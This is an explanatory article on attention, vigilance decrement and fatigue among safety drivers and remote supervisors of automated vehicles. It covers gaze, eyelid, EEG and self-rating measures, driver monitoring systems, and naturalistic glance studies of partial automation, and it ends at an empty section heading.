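# Attention and fatigue in people who supervise automated vehicles

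## Who supervises automated vehicles and why attention fades

An automated vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Companies test these vehicles on public roads and already run some as taxis and shuttles. People supervise many of them, either on board or remotely, to catch the system's mistakes or help it when it gets stuck. Most of the time there are no mistakes to catch. Psychologists began studying this kind of work in radar operators in the 1940s and soon found that people are not very good at it.

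### The supervising roles

The most familiar supervisor is the safety driver, a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a vehicle under test. Companies also use titles such as safety operator or autonomous specialist. *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), published by an industry body called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, lists two duties for this person, to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle if one occurs. Anticipating a failure is probably harder. A driver who waits until the car has visibly gone wrong may have only a second or two to respond, so the driver has to keep judging what the ADS will do next and whether it has detected a cyclist, for example, without steering or using the pedals. For early testing, the consortium also recommends a co-driver, who monitors the system's status and takes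 notes so that the safety driver can concentrate on safety.

A company can instead put a human monitor in the passenger seat with a control that stops the vehicle. The monitor watches the same road but cannot steer, so they can decide only whether and when to stop. A car that stops in a live traffic lane creates another hazard. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, lists five kinds of human user but does not include a passenger-seat monitor. Its nearest example is someone in the back seat during automated parking who holds down a button on the key fob and releases it to stop the car if a dog runs into its path.

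An automated shuttle is a small bus that follows a fixed route at low speed. An operator on board watches the road and can intervene. Passengers also ask the operator questions and need help with doors and ramps, which can draw the operator's attention away from the road.

Remote supervisors continuously watch one or more vehicles from a distance and must notice when one needs help. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote operation, Bogg, Birrell, Medojevic and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that a remote operator can simply replace a person on board. The remote operator's attention is split between tasks, the video arrives late, and under some proposed commercial models one person would be responsible for more than 30 vehicles. In a 2025 tutorial that Future Transport News covered, Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick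 said that people who watch several video feeds at once are particularly prone to reduced alertness. Remote supervisors also have less guidance than those on board. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers test drivers on board prototype vehicles but not remote ones.

In remote assistance, the vehicle sends a request for advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and the automated driving system (ADS) continues to do the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. This takes all the attention of ordinary driving, but the driver cannot feel the car and sees the road with a delay. Many people call this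 teleoperation, a word that SAE International avoids because writers use it inconsistently.

### Why a Level 4 vehicle has a safety driver

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives this rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At Level 3, an automated driving system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system drives within its stated conditions without needing anyone to take over, and if something breaks, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

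A Level 4 vehicle under test can have a safety driver because its level describes what the developer intends the system to do, whether or not the system can do it reliably yet. SAE International calls it incorrect to relabel a Level 4 prototype as Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. The driver supervises the vehicle while the developer finds out whether it can operate without supervision, as intended.

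A safety driver's work is much like that of an ordinary driver using partial automation (Level 2). Both watch the road with idle hands and are responsible for whatever happens. Studies of ordinary drivers therefore apply in part to safety drivers, but ordinary drivers have no special training and no employer who reviews footage of their driving.

### Watching and answering

SAE International distinguishes monitoring from what it calls receptivity, the ability to turn one's attention to a signal when it comes. In its example, a person can hear a telephone ring without having been monitoring the telephone. Safety drivers, passenger-seat monitors, shuttle operators and remote supervisors all have to monitor, while a remote assistant mostly has to be receptive.

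An automated driving system usually gives no warning before it makes a mistake, so a supervisor who has looked away or drifted off misses it. Most lapses have no consequences because nothing goes wrong during them, so supervisors get almost no feedback about how well they are watching.

Request-based work goes wrong in more visible ways. The operator can answer late. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remote help for automated vehicles at road works, gave operators one to four requests at once. Its results indicate that timely responses became harder as the number of vehicles rose, and operators with four vehicles differed widely in how they coped. The answer can also be wrong. Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the help Waymo's remote staff give its robotaxis appears to include identifying the colour of a traffic light, and an error could send a car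 through a red light. Finally, the vehicle may never request help because its software has misread the scene without detecting any uncertainty, in which case even an alert assistant is no use.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a vehicle needs one human intervention every 10,000 miles and averages 25 mph in city traffic. Then:

10,000 miles ÷ 25 mph = 400 hours

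A test driver would therefore watch for an average of 400 hours before each intervention, or fifty days at eight hours a day. If interventions come at random, the chance of one occurring in a two-hour stint is about 0.5%. If better software made interventions ten times rarer, the average wait would grow to 4,000 hours, roughly two working years. The consortium's guide acknowledges that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer.

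*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on drivers using partial automation, cites an analysis of one vehicle on public roads that required driver input only every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, that is every two and a half to about four hours, a long interval by the standards of vigilance research.

Better software can make a supervised vehicle safer overall even if the supervisor misses a larger share of failures, because the danger depends on the number of failures multiplied by the share missed. In a million miles, the first vehicle above has 100 failures, and a supervisor who misses 5% of them misses five. The improved vehicle has ten failures, so its supervisor would have to miss half of them to cancel the improvement. But a company that assumes its supervisors catch 95% of failures, because they did so when failures were common, may be overestimating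 how many they catch now.

### Why attention fades

The best-established mechanism is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. According to McWilliams and Ward, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

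These figures do not apply exactly to a car, because a safety driver on a city street has far more to look at than someone watching a blank radar screen, even though ADS failures are rare. Still, working practice differs greatly from the laboratory figures. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests a baseline of one 15-minute break for every two hours of ADS operation, and acknowledges that there is no definitive body of research on shift limits for test drivers.

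Researchers also disagree about why attention fades. Underload theory holds that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Overload theory holds that sustaining attention is hard work, even when nothing happens, and that the capacity for it runs out. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, suggest that the two theories may describe different kinds of fatigue. The distinction matters in practice because giving supervisors more to do might help those who suffer from underload, but would presumably make things worse for those whose capacity has run out.

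Passive fatigue is tiredness caused by a monotonous, undemanding task, and it doesn't require lost sleep or a long shift. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study, tried to induce it in 21 minutes. Its participants had no supervising job and sat idle in an automated vehicle for seven three-minute laps of a featureless circuit. Sleep-related fatigue comes from time spent awake and the body's daily clock, so a safety driver on a night shift may well have both kinds. A company that checks only whether its staff have slept will miss part of the problem, because a well-rested driver can still develop passive fatigue on a monotonous route.

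Automation complacency means reduced monitoring of a system because it has seldom failed. The vigilance decrement develops within a single stint of watching, but complacency can build over weeks of good performance, and a short break is unlikely to fix it. It is partly reasonable, because someone who has watched for 400 hours without incident has quite good evidence that the next minute will be uneventful too. Bainbridge expected plant operators to stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long period. The consortium's answer is to recruit people who are interested in new technology without being naively confident in it, and who expect failure during testing, though that expectation is hard to maintain after ten weeks without incident.

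Outsiders notice distraction most easily because a phone in the hand shows up on camera. It often results from the monotony of the task. Chong and Baldwin describe how people in an under-stimulating task take up other activities to raise their arousal and relieve their boredom, and McWilliams and Ward report that drivers are more likely to use a smartphone when partial automation is on. The consortium's guide forbids safety drivers to use personal devices, but such a rule can't prevent mind-wandering, which may happen while the eyes stay on the road. Chong and Baldwin cite a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues in which participants monitored a car that steered and controlled its own speed. By the end, participants reported more mind-wandering and tended to react more slowly to sounds.

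*A conceptual framework and taxonomy for understanding and categorizing driver inattention* (Engström, Monk, Hanowski and colleagues, 2013), by a working group of American and European researchers, divides inattention into insufficient attention, as when a safety driver is drowsy, and misdirected attention, as when a safety driver reads messages. The group defines inattention as a mismatch between where a driver's attention goes and what safe driving demands at that moment, and deliberately leaves blame out of the definition. This suits remote supervision rather well, because someone who studies one vehicle's camera feed while another vehicle gets into trouble has misdirected attention but may have done nothing wrong.

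### The irony of automation

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, and her argument is more about the design of the supervisor's job than the supervisor's frailty. Engineers install automation because it does the work better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the difficult ones. Skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has only monitored for months may perform more like a beginner when taking over, at a point when something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes the same sudden demand in vehicle supervision, where attention fades during long routine watching and a rare hazard then requires a great deal of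 it at once.

Giving supervisors something to do has a poor record of keeping them attentive. Bainbridge noted that plant managers made operators log instrument readings, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Railways tried pedals and buttons that train drivers had to press at intervals to show they were awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reviews early studies in which drivers learned to operate these devices automatically, even when their vigilance had dropped.

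Bainbridge observed that plant operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A safety driver whose attention has drifted has only seconds to understand the situation and respond. She concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop that fast and without warning, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Road testing seems to conflict with this advice, since the safety driver is there because nobody has yet shown the automatic response to be reliable. The best reply is that many road hazards do give warning. A pedestrian walks towards the kerb before stepping off it, so a driver who is watching can be ready to brake before the automated driving system makes a mistake.

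## How attention and sleepiness are measured

Researchers can't observe a supervisor's attention directly, so they record signs of it, such as where the eyes point, how far the eyelids have dropped and how quickly the person presses a button. They developed most of these measures by studying ordinary drivers. Nearly all of them also work for safety drivers, except those that rely on how the person steers.

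### Recording where the eyes point

The simplest method is to film the driver's face and have people watch the video and mark where the driver looks. A human coder can usually tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in their lap, but not which of two pedestrians they are looking at. Manual coding is also slow. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, point out that it limits how much driving a study can cover and cannot support a real-time system.

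Eye-tracking glasses use small cameras to film the wearer's eyes and the scene in front of them, and software marks the point of gaze on the image of the scene. This can show that the wearer's gaze landed on a particular cyclist. But the wearer always knows they are being recorded, the glasses slip, and few people would want to wear them for a whole shift.

A driver-facing camera sits on the dashboard or steering column and usually lights the face with infrared so that it works at night. Software estimates where the head and eyes point. The driver wears no equipment, which makes this the most practical method for months of routine work. Morando and colleagues used such a camera in ten Volvos that ordinary people drove in western Sweden. It recorded gaze 60 times a second but classified it only as "on path" or "off path". To clean the signal, the researchers treated any look away shorter than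 0.3 seconds as a blink. This probably removed some real glances, which can be about that short. The glance lengths still agreed well with those that human coders had found in two large American studies.

### Eyes-off-road time, percent road centre and single glances

The most common summary is eyes-off-road time:

eyes-off-road time = seconds spent looking away ÷ seconds observed

Percent road centre is the share of time that the gaze falls in a region around the road ahead. Morando and colleagues defined this region as an ellipse 20 degrees wide and 14 degrees high. If all gaze outside the region counts as off-road, a percent road centre of 84% means an eyes-off-road time of 16%.

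Both measures are totals, so they don't show how long each look away from the road lasted. Suppose two safety drivers each spend one minute of an hour looking at a phone, one in sixty looks of one second and the other in six looks of ten seconds. Their eyes-off-road time is identical, but the second driver is taking much bigger risks. Researchers therefore also time each off-road glance, meaning one unbroken look away, and report the share longer than a set limit, usually 2 seconds.

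Drivers also need long enough looks at the road between looks away, so timing only the looks away is not enough. Morando and colleagues count on-road glances shorter than one second, which may be too brief to take in how the traffic is moving. A second paper on the same cars, *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2020), picked out stretches in which drivers kept switching between the road and something else. Each stretch had at least three looks away, with no more than three seconds on the road between them. Percent road centre was about 50% in these stretches, against about 80% in routine driving, and it was the only measure that changed. The typical look away lasted only about 0.8 seconds, so a check for long glances would have missed most of this switching.

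### The 2-second threshold

The 2-second limit comes largely from the 100-Car study, in which American researchers fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars and recorded everyday driving. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) reports that glances totalling more than 2 seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving.

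The two-second threshold for looking away from the road applies to the total time in a six-second window, which runs from five seconds before the event that sets off a crash or near-crash to one second after it. Two glances of 1.1 seconds each would therefore exceed the threshold. Many later studies apply the two-second figure to single glances, which is a slightly different claim.

The 2.0-second threshold is a reasonable convention for comparing supervisors, but it doesn't measure their crash risk. Risk doesn't change abruptly at 2.0 seconds. As Morando and colleagues note, crashes can follow quite short glances, because when a driver looks away matters more than for how long. The drivers in the 100-Car study were also steering and braking themselves. For a safety driver, a two-second glance away is presumably less dangerous while the ADS is working properly, and possibly more dangerous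 when it isn't, since the driver must first realise that they need to intervene.

### Do mirrors count as road?

Klauer and colleagues also found that brief glances to scan the surroundings lowered the risk. This is a problem for the many studies that count a look at a mirror as a look away from the road. The Swedish camera recorded mirror checks and looks at a phone in the same way, so the two could not be told apart in its data.

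Whether glances at the mirrors count as looking at the road can change the results a good deal. Suppose a supervisor makes 600 off-road glances in an hour, with mirrors counted as off-road. The glances take up 16% of the time, and 38 last longer than 2 seconds. If a third of them go to the mirrors and have the same mix of lengths as the rest, counting mirrors as road would cut eyes-off-road time to just under 11% and the number of long glances to about 25, with no change in the supervisor's behavior.

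Whether mirrors count as off-road also affects how long a glance is measured to be. Someone who looks at a phone for 1.2 seconds, then at a mirror for 1.0 second, then at the road has made one off-road glance of 2.2 seconds if mirrors count as off-road, and one of 1.2 seconds if they don't. Studies that classify mirrors differently can't be compared directly, and a company that counts them as off-road may penalise its most careful staff for checking them. A more laborious alternative is to list the glances that each situation requires, such as a look to the left at a junction, and score whether the person made them.

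### Why the distribution matters more than the mean

Most looks away are short and a few are very long, so a graph of their lengths has a long tail to the right. Morando and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fits this pattern well, which means that the logarithms of the glance lengths follow the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe it, the median and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms). Then:

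mean glance = median × exp(spread² ÷ 2)

share of glances over 2 s = 1 − Φ(ln(2 ÷ median) ÷ spread)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a supervisor whose glances have a median of 0.8 seconds and a spread of 0.6, the logarithm of 2 ÷ 0.8 is 0.916, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.53. About 94% of the bell curve lies below that, so about 6% of glances exceed 2 seconds. The table compares this supervisor with two others, each making 600 off-road glances an hour. The figures are illustrative.

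| Median | Spread | Mean | Glances over 2 s | Total time off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 0.6 | 0.96 s | 6% (38 an hour) | 16% |
| 1.0 s | 0.6 | 1.20 s | 12% (74 an hour) | 20% |
| 0.7 s | 0.8 | 0.96 s | 9% (57 an hour) | 16% |

When the median rises from 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, total time off the road goes up by only four percentage points, which a manager might well ignore, but the number of long glances nearly doubles. The supervisor in the bottom row makes 50% more long glances than the one in the top row, even though their mean and total are the same and the bottom row's median is lower, so averages would not reveal the difference.

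The example is close to real behaviour. In the time-sharing stretches, Morando and colleagues estimated a median glance duration of 0.83 to 0.85 seconds, with a spread of about 0.5. In their broader sample of normal driving, about 4% of off-road glances exceeded 2 seconds. Drivers also differ, so a fleet average can hide one driver who takes far more long glances than the rest.

### Looking is not noticing

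Gaze measures can't show whether people notice what they look at, even with better cameras. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review of more than 175 behavioural studies, describes people missing things that they are looking straight at. Accident researchers call these "looked but failed to see" errors. In a typical case, a driver at a T-junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. In some experiments, drivers missed changes to traffic signs even though the researchers had told them to look for changes. The review also links "zoning out" on familiar routes with reduced attention to signs, which is a worry for safety drivers who cover the same streets every day.

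Gaze measurements can also underestimate what people notice, because people can shift their attention without moving their eyes, and peripheral vision picks up a good deal. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane with peripheral vision alone, although they then respond slowly when the car ahead brakes. A supervisor looking at a dashboard display may still detect a large movement ahead.

The fovea, the part of the eye that sees fine detail, covers a circle about 2 degrees across, but the ellipse that Morando and colleagues counted as "on path" has about 70 times that area. Someone can score 100% on percent road centre while looking at a billboard or an empty patch of sky, or while thinking about something other than driving.

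### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A more direct approach is to present events that call for a response and count how many the person catches. The hit rate is the share of these events that the person responds to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that they respond to.

A falling hit rate on its own is ambiguous. The person may have become worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones, or may simply have become more reluctant to act. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

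d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose a safety driver in a simulator meets 40 events that need braking and 200 similar-looking events that don't.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36 of 40 (90%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2.56 |
| Later, more reluctant to brake | 28 of 40 (70%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 2.58 |
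| Later, less able to tell | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1.81 |

In both later cases the driver misses 12 events instead of four. The driver who is reluctant to brake can still tell the events apart as well as before, and may only need to hear that unnecessary braking is acceptable. The other driver can no longer tell them apart and probably needs a break.

*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, in which people did the same 40-minute detection task while driving manually and while supervising partial automation. Hit rates fell in both conditions. Sensitivity fell only under partial automation, where false alarms also became more common, so those participants had not just become more cautious about responding.

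Such measurements need many events. At the earlier illustration's rate of one intervention every 400 hours, a safety driver would need 16,000 hours, or about eight working years, to encounter 40 real events. Researchers therefore have to stage events, but staging many makes the task less monotonous than the real job. Nine of the 20 papers on partial automation listed in McWilliams and Ward's review used a single critical event per drive or experiment. One event gives a reaction time for each person, but it can't show whether that person usually catches such events.

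Researchers can also use a reaction-time test such as the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person watches a screen for several minutes and presses a button whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable times. Slow responses and lapses become more common with sleep loss. The test is cheap, and people can't easily fake a good score, but they have to stop supervising to take it, and the change of task may wake them up. Researchers can instead ask for button presses during the drive, but this gives the supervisor an extra job, and people may come to respond by habit. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* describes this habit in train drivers, who respond with pedals and buttons.

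### Asking people how sleepy they are

The events a supervisor might miss are rare, so many studies measure the state that makes a miss likely. Sleepiness is particularly important to measure. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, a re-analysis of the 100-Car recordings, found that the odds of a crash or near-crash were nearly 39 times as high when the driver was drowsy (odds ratio 38.7). The odds ratio was 2.3 for secondary tasks that needed more than two glances away or more than two button presses.

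The usual self-rating scale for sleepiness is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Level 7 means sleepy but making no effort to stay awake, and level 8 means sleepy and making some effort. The KSS takes seconds to answer and needs no equipment. But the question interrupts the monotony, and sleepy people do not always judge their own sleepiness accurately.

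*Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026) reports how well several measures detect drowsiness, using data from 61 normally rested people who drove an instrumented vehicle on real roads in conditions dull enough to make them drowsy. Because there is no perfect measure of drowsiness, the analysts used four different reference standards. The drivers' own ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) had hit rates of 64% to 74% and false-alarm rates of 22% to 32%. Researchers' ratings, eyelid measures and ratings by trained observers all had higher hit rates.

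The drivers tended to rate themselves as sleepier than the researchers rated them at the same moments. Paid safety drivers might well underreport their sleepiness if admitting it means losing a shift.

### Eyelids

Blinks tend to get longer as people get sleepier, and a camera can time them. The train-driver paper cites an on-road study of severely sleep-deprived people in which blink measures reliably detected impaired driving. But in the paper's own experiments, blink duration showed no clear change after an hour of tiring mental work. Blink duration may be a better sign of sleep loss than of mental fatigue, but the experiments included only 14 drivers in a simulator and six on real trains, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

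PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure, is the best-established eyelid measure:

PERCLOS = time with the eyelids mostly closed ÷ time observed

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a person's eyes are mostly closed, which usually means that the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil, though some researchers use 70%. If a supervisor's lids are that low for six seconds out of a minute, PERCLOS is 10%. Its reputation rests largely on a laboratory comparison of drowsiness measures for the US government. The official summary, *PERCLOS*, calls it the most reliable and valid of them. The final report, *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue* (Dinges, Mallis and colleagues, 1998), describes it as an index of lapses in visual attention, which is close to what a supervisor's employer wants to know.

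PERCLOS needs a minute or more of data to be stable, and it misses people who daydream with their eyes open. It also tends to rise late. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, a 2025 pilot study, notes that most methods detect drowsiness only once arousal has already dropped markedly, for example when the eyelids or head begin to droop. Some researchers hope that facial expression will give an earlier sign. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection*, a 2026 review, describes work that tracked nine facial muscles during an hour of monotonous simulated driving to find which ones change as people become sleepy.

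### Brain, heart and breathing

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. Power in the slower rhythms, theta (4 to 8 cycles a second) and alpha (8 to 12), often increases when people are tired. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 mostly young people drive a simulator manually for an hour and supervise its partial automation for another hour. Theta, alpha and the faster beta rhythm increased over time and were higher under automation. PERCLOS, the proportion of time the eyes are mostly closed, was also higher under automation. The EEG changes became statistically significant earlier than the behavioural ones, so EEG might allow an earlier warning.

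By contrast, the train-driver experiments found no clear fatigue pattern in EEG, but breathing rate and heart-rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) changed as expected in both the simulator and the real cab. Vibration and poor sensor connections caused many measurement problems in the real trains.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The railway researchers tired their participants with an hour-long memory task, which takes effort, whereas Scanlon's participants got tired by watching. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of memory task as a comparison in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, a simulator study of Level 3 driving. Their participants were more fatigued after 50 minutes of automated driving with nothing to do than while doing the memory task. After the idle drive, 80% had signs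 of sleepiness, heart rate had fallen, and blink rate and heart-rate variability had risen.

Coyne and colleagues also found that beta power fell relative to the other rhythms, whereas in Scanlon's experiment it rose. The two groups calculated beta power differently, which is a good reason not to apply one laboratory's EEG threshold in another. Heart measures are easier to collect, with a chest strap or possibly a watch, but stress, caffeine and movement affect them too. For now, heart measures are more useful for comparing a person with their own baseline than for deciding whether a supervisor is fit to continue.

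### Predicting sleepiness from the rota

Mathematical models can estimate sleepiness without observing the person. They usually combine a pressure to sleep, which builds up during waking hours and falls during sleep, with a daily body-clock rhythm that reaches its low point in the early morning. Some also include time spent on the task. A safety driver who got up at 7 a.m. and is still working at 4 a.m. has been awake for 21 hours and is near that low point, so any such model will predict high sleepiness.

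A company can run a fatigue model on next month's rota, before anyone is tired, which is an advantage over a camera. But it predicts fatigue for an average person with the sleep history entered. It can't account for a crying baby or a cold unless the driver reports them, and it gives little information about passive fatigue.

### How well driver monitoring systems work

Driver monitoring systems use some of these measures in software that warns the person being monitored, and sometimes their employer. The accuracy of these products is uncertain. In *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) found no published evaluation that used a standardised test to measure how accurately products on the market detect drowsiness or distraction.

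Deans and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which camera systems detected drowsiness with 72% to almost 100% accuracy, systems that use brain or heart signals with 70% to 97%, and systems that use the vehicle's movement with as low as 62%. They warn that researchers used different tests and datasets, and that in many datasets people only pretended to be drowsy, for instance by faking yawns. Accuracy also depends on how many levels of drowsiness the system has to distinguish. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario*, a 2025 overview, reports that one model using heart rate and breathing was right 91% of the time with three levels, but only 67% with five.

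A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often a system gives false alarms. Suppose a system checks a supervisor 1,000 times and the person is drowsy in 50 of those checks. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, it gives 35 correct warnings and about 238 wrong ones, so only one warning in eight is correct. Most people would soon ignore it. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would give only 19 wrong warnings, and about two in three of all its warnings would be correct. *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* found that combining several measures improved overall accuracy, which is probably the most realistic way to reach a false-alarm rate that low.

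Many cars infer drowsiness from small steering corrections or from weaving in the lane. In the 61-driver data, weaving and lane deviations reliably separated alert drivers from drowsy ones. When an ADS is steering, however, these signs reflect its driving, so they can't show whether the supervisor is drowsy. Deans and colleagues add that vehicle-based methods typically work only at speeds above those of city traffic, and much of the testing of automated taxis takes place in city traffic.

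European Union law sets a modest minimum for driver monitoring systems. A drowsiness system must warn by KSS level 8, when the driver is already struggling to stay awake, and the manufacturer can validate it with as few as ten people. A distraction system must warn after a driver has looked down, towards where a phone might be, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. Of the 74 long glances an hour in the middle row of the glance table, only about 11 last longer than 3.5 seconds. Even if all 74 were towards a phone, a system that only just met the rule could give no warning for the other 63. Repeated one-second glances would never reach either limit.

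Fleet operators can buy separate units, which vary a lot. Deans and colleagues describe one that, according to its manual, doesn't work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. Another, Guardian by Seeing Machines, sends clips to human analysts, who confirm fatigue before alerting the fleet manager. The company claims that Guardian cuts fatigue-related events by 93% but doesn't explain how it calculated this. Human review may well reduce false alarms, though Deans and colleagues found no independent data on it.

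A monitoring system can detect a safety driver who is looking at a phone or falling asleep, but even with perfect gaze measurement it cannot dependably detect one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. The EU rule covers only visual distraction, on the ground that products for detecting cognitive distraction are still immature.

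## Where drivers look when they supervise partial automation

Most of the evidence on how people supervise a car that steers itself comes from ordinary drivers using partial automation (SAE Level 2). Researchers have filmed a few hundred of them on public roads, usually for weeks at a time, in their own cars or borrowed ones. Nobody has published a comparable study of paid safety drivers.

If ordinary drivers can look straight at an obstacle and fail to act, safety drivers probably can too. Measurements of how much ordinary drivers look away apply much less well to safety drivers, because training, phone bans and an employer who reviews footage should make them look away less.

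*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) recorded Boston commutes that included an average of only 13 minutes on limited-access roads, whereas a safety driver may watch for two hours before a break. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) found that ten Dutch drivers used partial automation for about 60% of their time on highways but less than 8% of their time on roads with limits below 70 km/h. Nearly all the glance data therefore come from fast, simple roads. In a city, a good supervisor also has to look often at side streets and pavements.

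### A small effect in Sweden

Morando and colleagues analysed 163 hours of driving by 17 people in their camera-equipped Volvos. The analysis included only straight stretches driven above 60 km/h without hard braking or warnings, so the results describe calm driving. The assistance combined adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with a lane keeping aid that nudged the steering when the car neared a lane marking. Drivers therefore had to steer more than they would in a car that keeps itself centred.

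Drivers spent slightly less time looking at the path ahead with assistance on. The share of off-road glances longer than 2 seconds didn't change reliably. Glances at the road became longer, and fewer lasted less than a second.

Looks at the road got longer and looks away stayed the same length, which should have raised the share of time spent looking at the road, but that share fell. The researchers left broken-up glances out of one calculation and kept them in the other, which may be enough to explain the discrepancy. The comparison is also mostly between different drivers, because only three people drove in both conditions. The safest reading is that mild assistance on an easy road changed people's glances very little.

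### Owners and borrowers

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, found a much larger effect, but only in one of their two datasets. The three researchers, from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, did the analysis for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. One dataset covers 50 privately owned cars over a year, and the other covers 120 people who each borrowed a car with partial automation for four weeks. All of them lived in or around Washington, D.C.

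Analysts coded 10-second clips for the owners and 15-second clips for the borrowers. They counted every look away from the forward road as off-road, including mirror checks, but recorded which looks were unrelated to driving. Subtracting those unrelated looks gives the third column of this table.

| | Time off road | Mirrors, instruments and other driving-related looks | Looks unrelated to driving | Off-road glances over 2 s |
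|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, automation off | 13.0% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Owners, automation on | 20.3% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Borrowers, automation off | 18.1% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Borrowers, automation on | 16.8% | 11.1% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

Owners spent about 50% more time looking away from the road with the automation on, and nearly all of the increase was time spent looking at phones, passengers, the centre console and similar things. The percentage increase would be larger if glances at mirrors counted as looking at the road, because time spent looking at things unrelated to driving more than doubled. Owners also had 1.8 times the odds of doing something that occupied their eyes or hands when the automation was on. During secondary tasks, they looked away from the road 29% of the time with automation on and 18% with it off.

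The owners' share of long glances rose from 0.2% to 4.4%, but the 0.2% was probably unusually low. The clips with automation off contain only about 330 off-road glances, so 0.2% is probably a single glance. Without automation, the borrowers' figure was 3.3% and the Swedish one was about 4%, so the owners' 4.4% seems fairly ordinary.

For the borrowers, total time off the road was not reliably different with automation on. They actually spent less time looking at unrelated things.

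Dunn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experience with the system. They propose that new users test the system and don't quite trust it, then settle into habits, and eventually rely on it too much. The borrowers had used it for four weeks, and the owners for much longer. This explanation is plausible, but the groups also differed in other ways. People who buy a car with these features may be keener to use them. The analysts also matched each automated clip from an owner with a manual clip from the same driver at a similar speed, time and day of the week. They didn't do this for the borrowers, so some of the borrowers' manual clips may come from easier traffic.

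Crash and near-crash rates did not change in line with drivers' glances. Owners had 0.23 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 minutes with some form of driver assistance on and 0.20 with it off, which is not a reliable difference. Among the borrowers, whose glances had barely changed, the rate was 0.20 with assistance on and 0.10 with it off. That difference was statistically significant, but it is based on 24 events against 30, and the researchers didn't adjust it for road or traffic. Neither dataset is therefore a sound basis for estimating a change in crash risk from a change in glances.

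### Does experience make drivers look away more?

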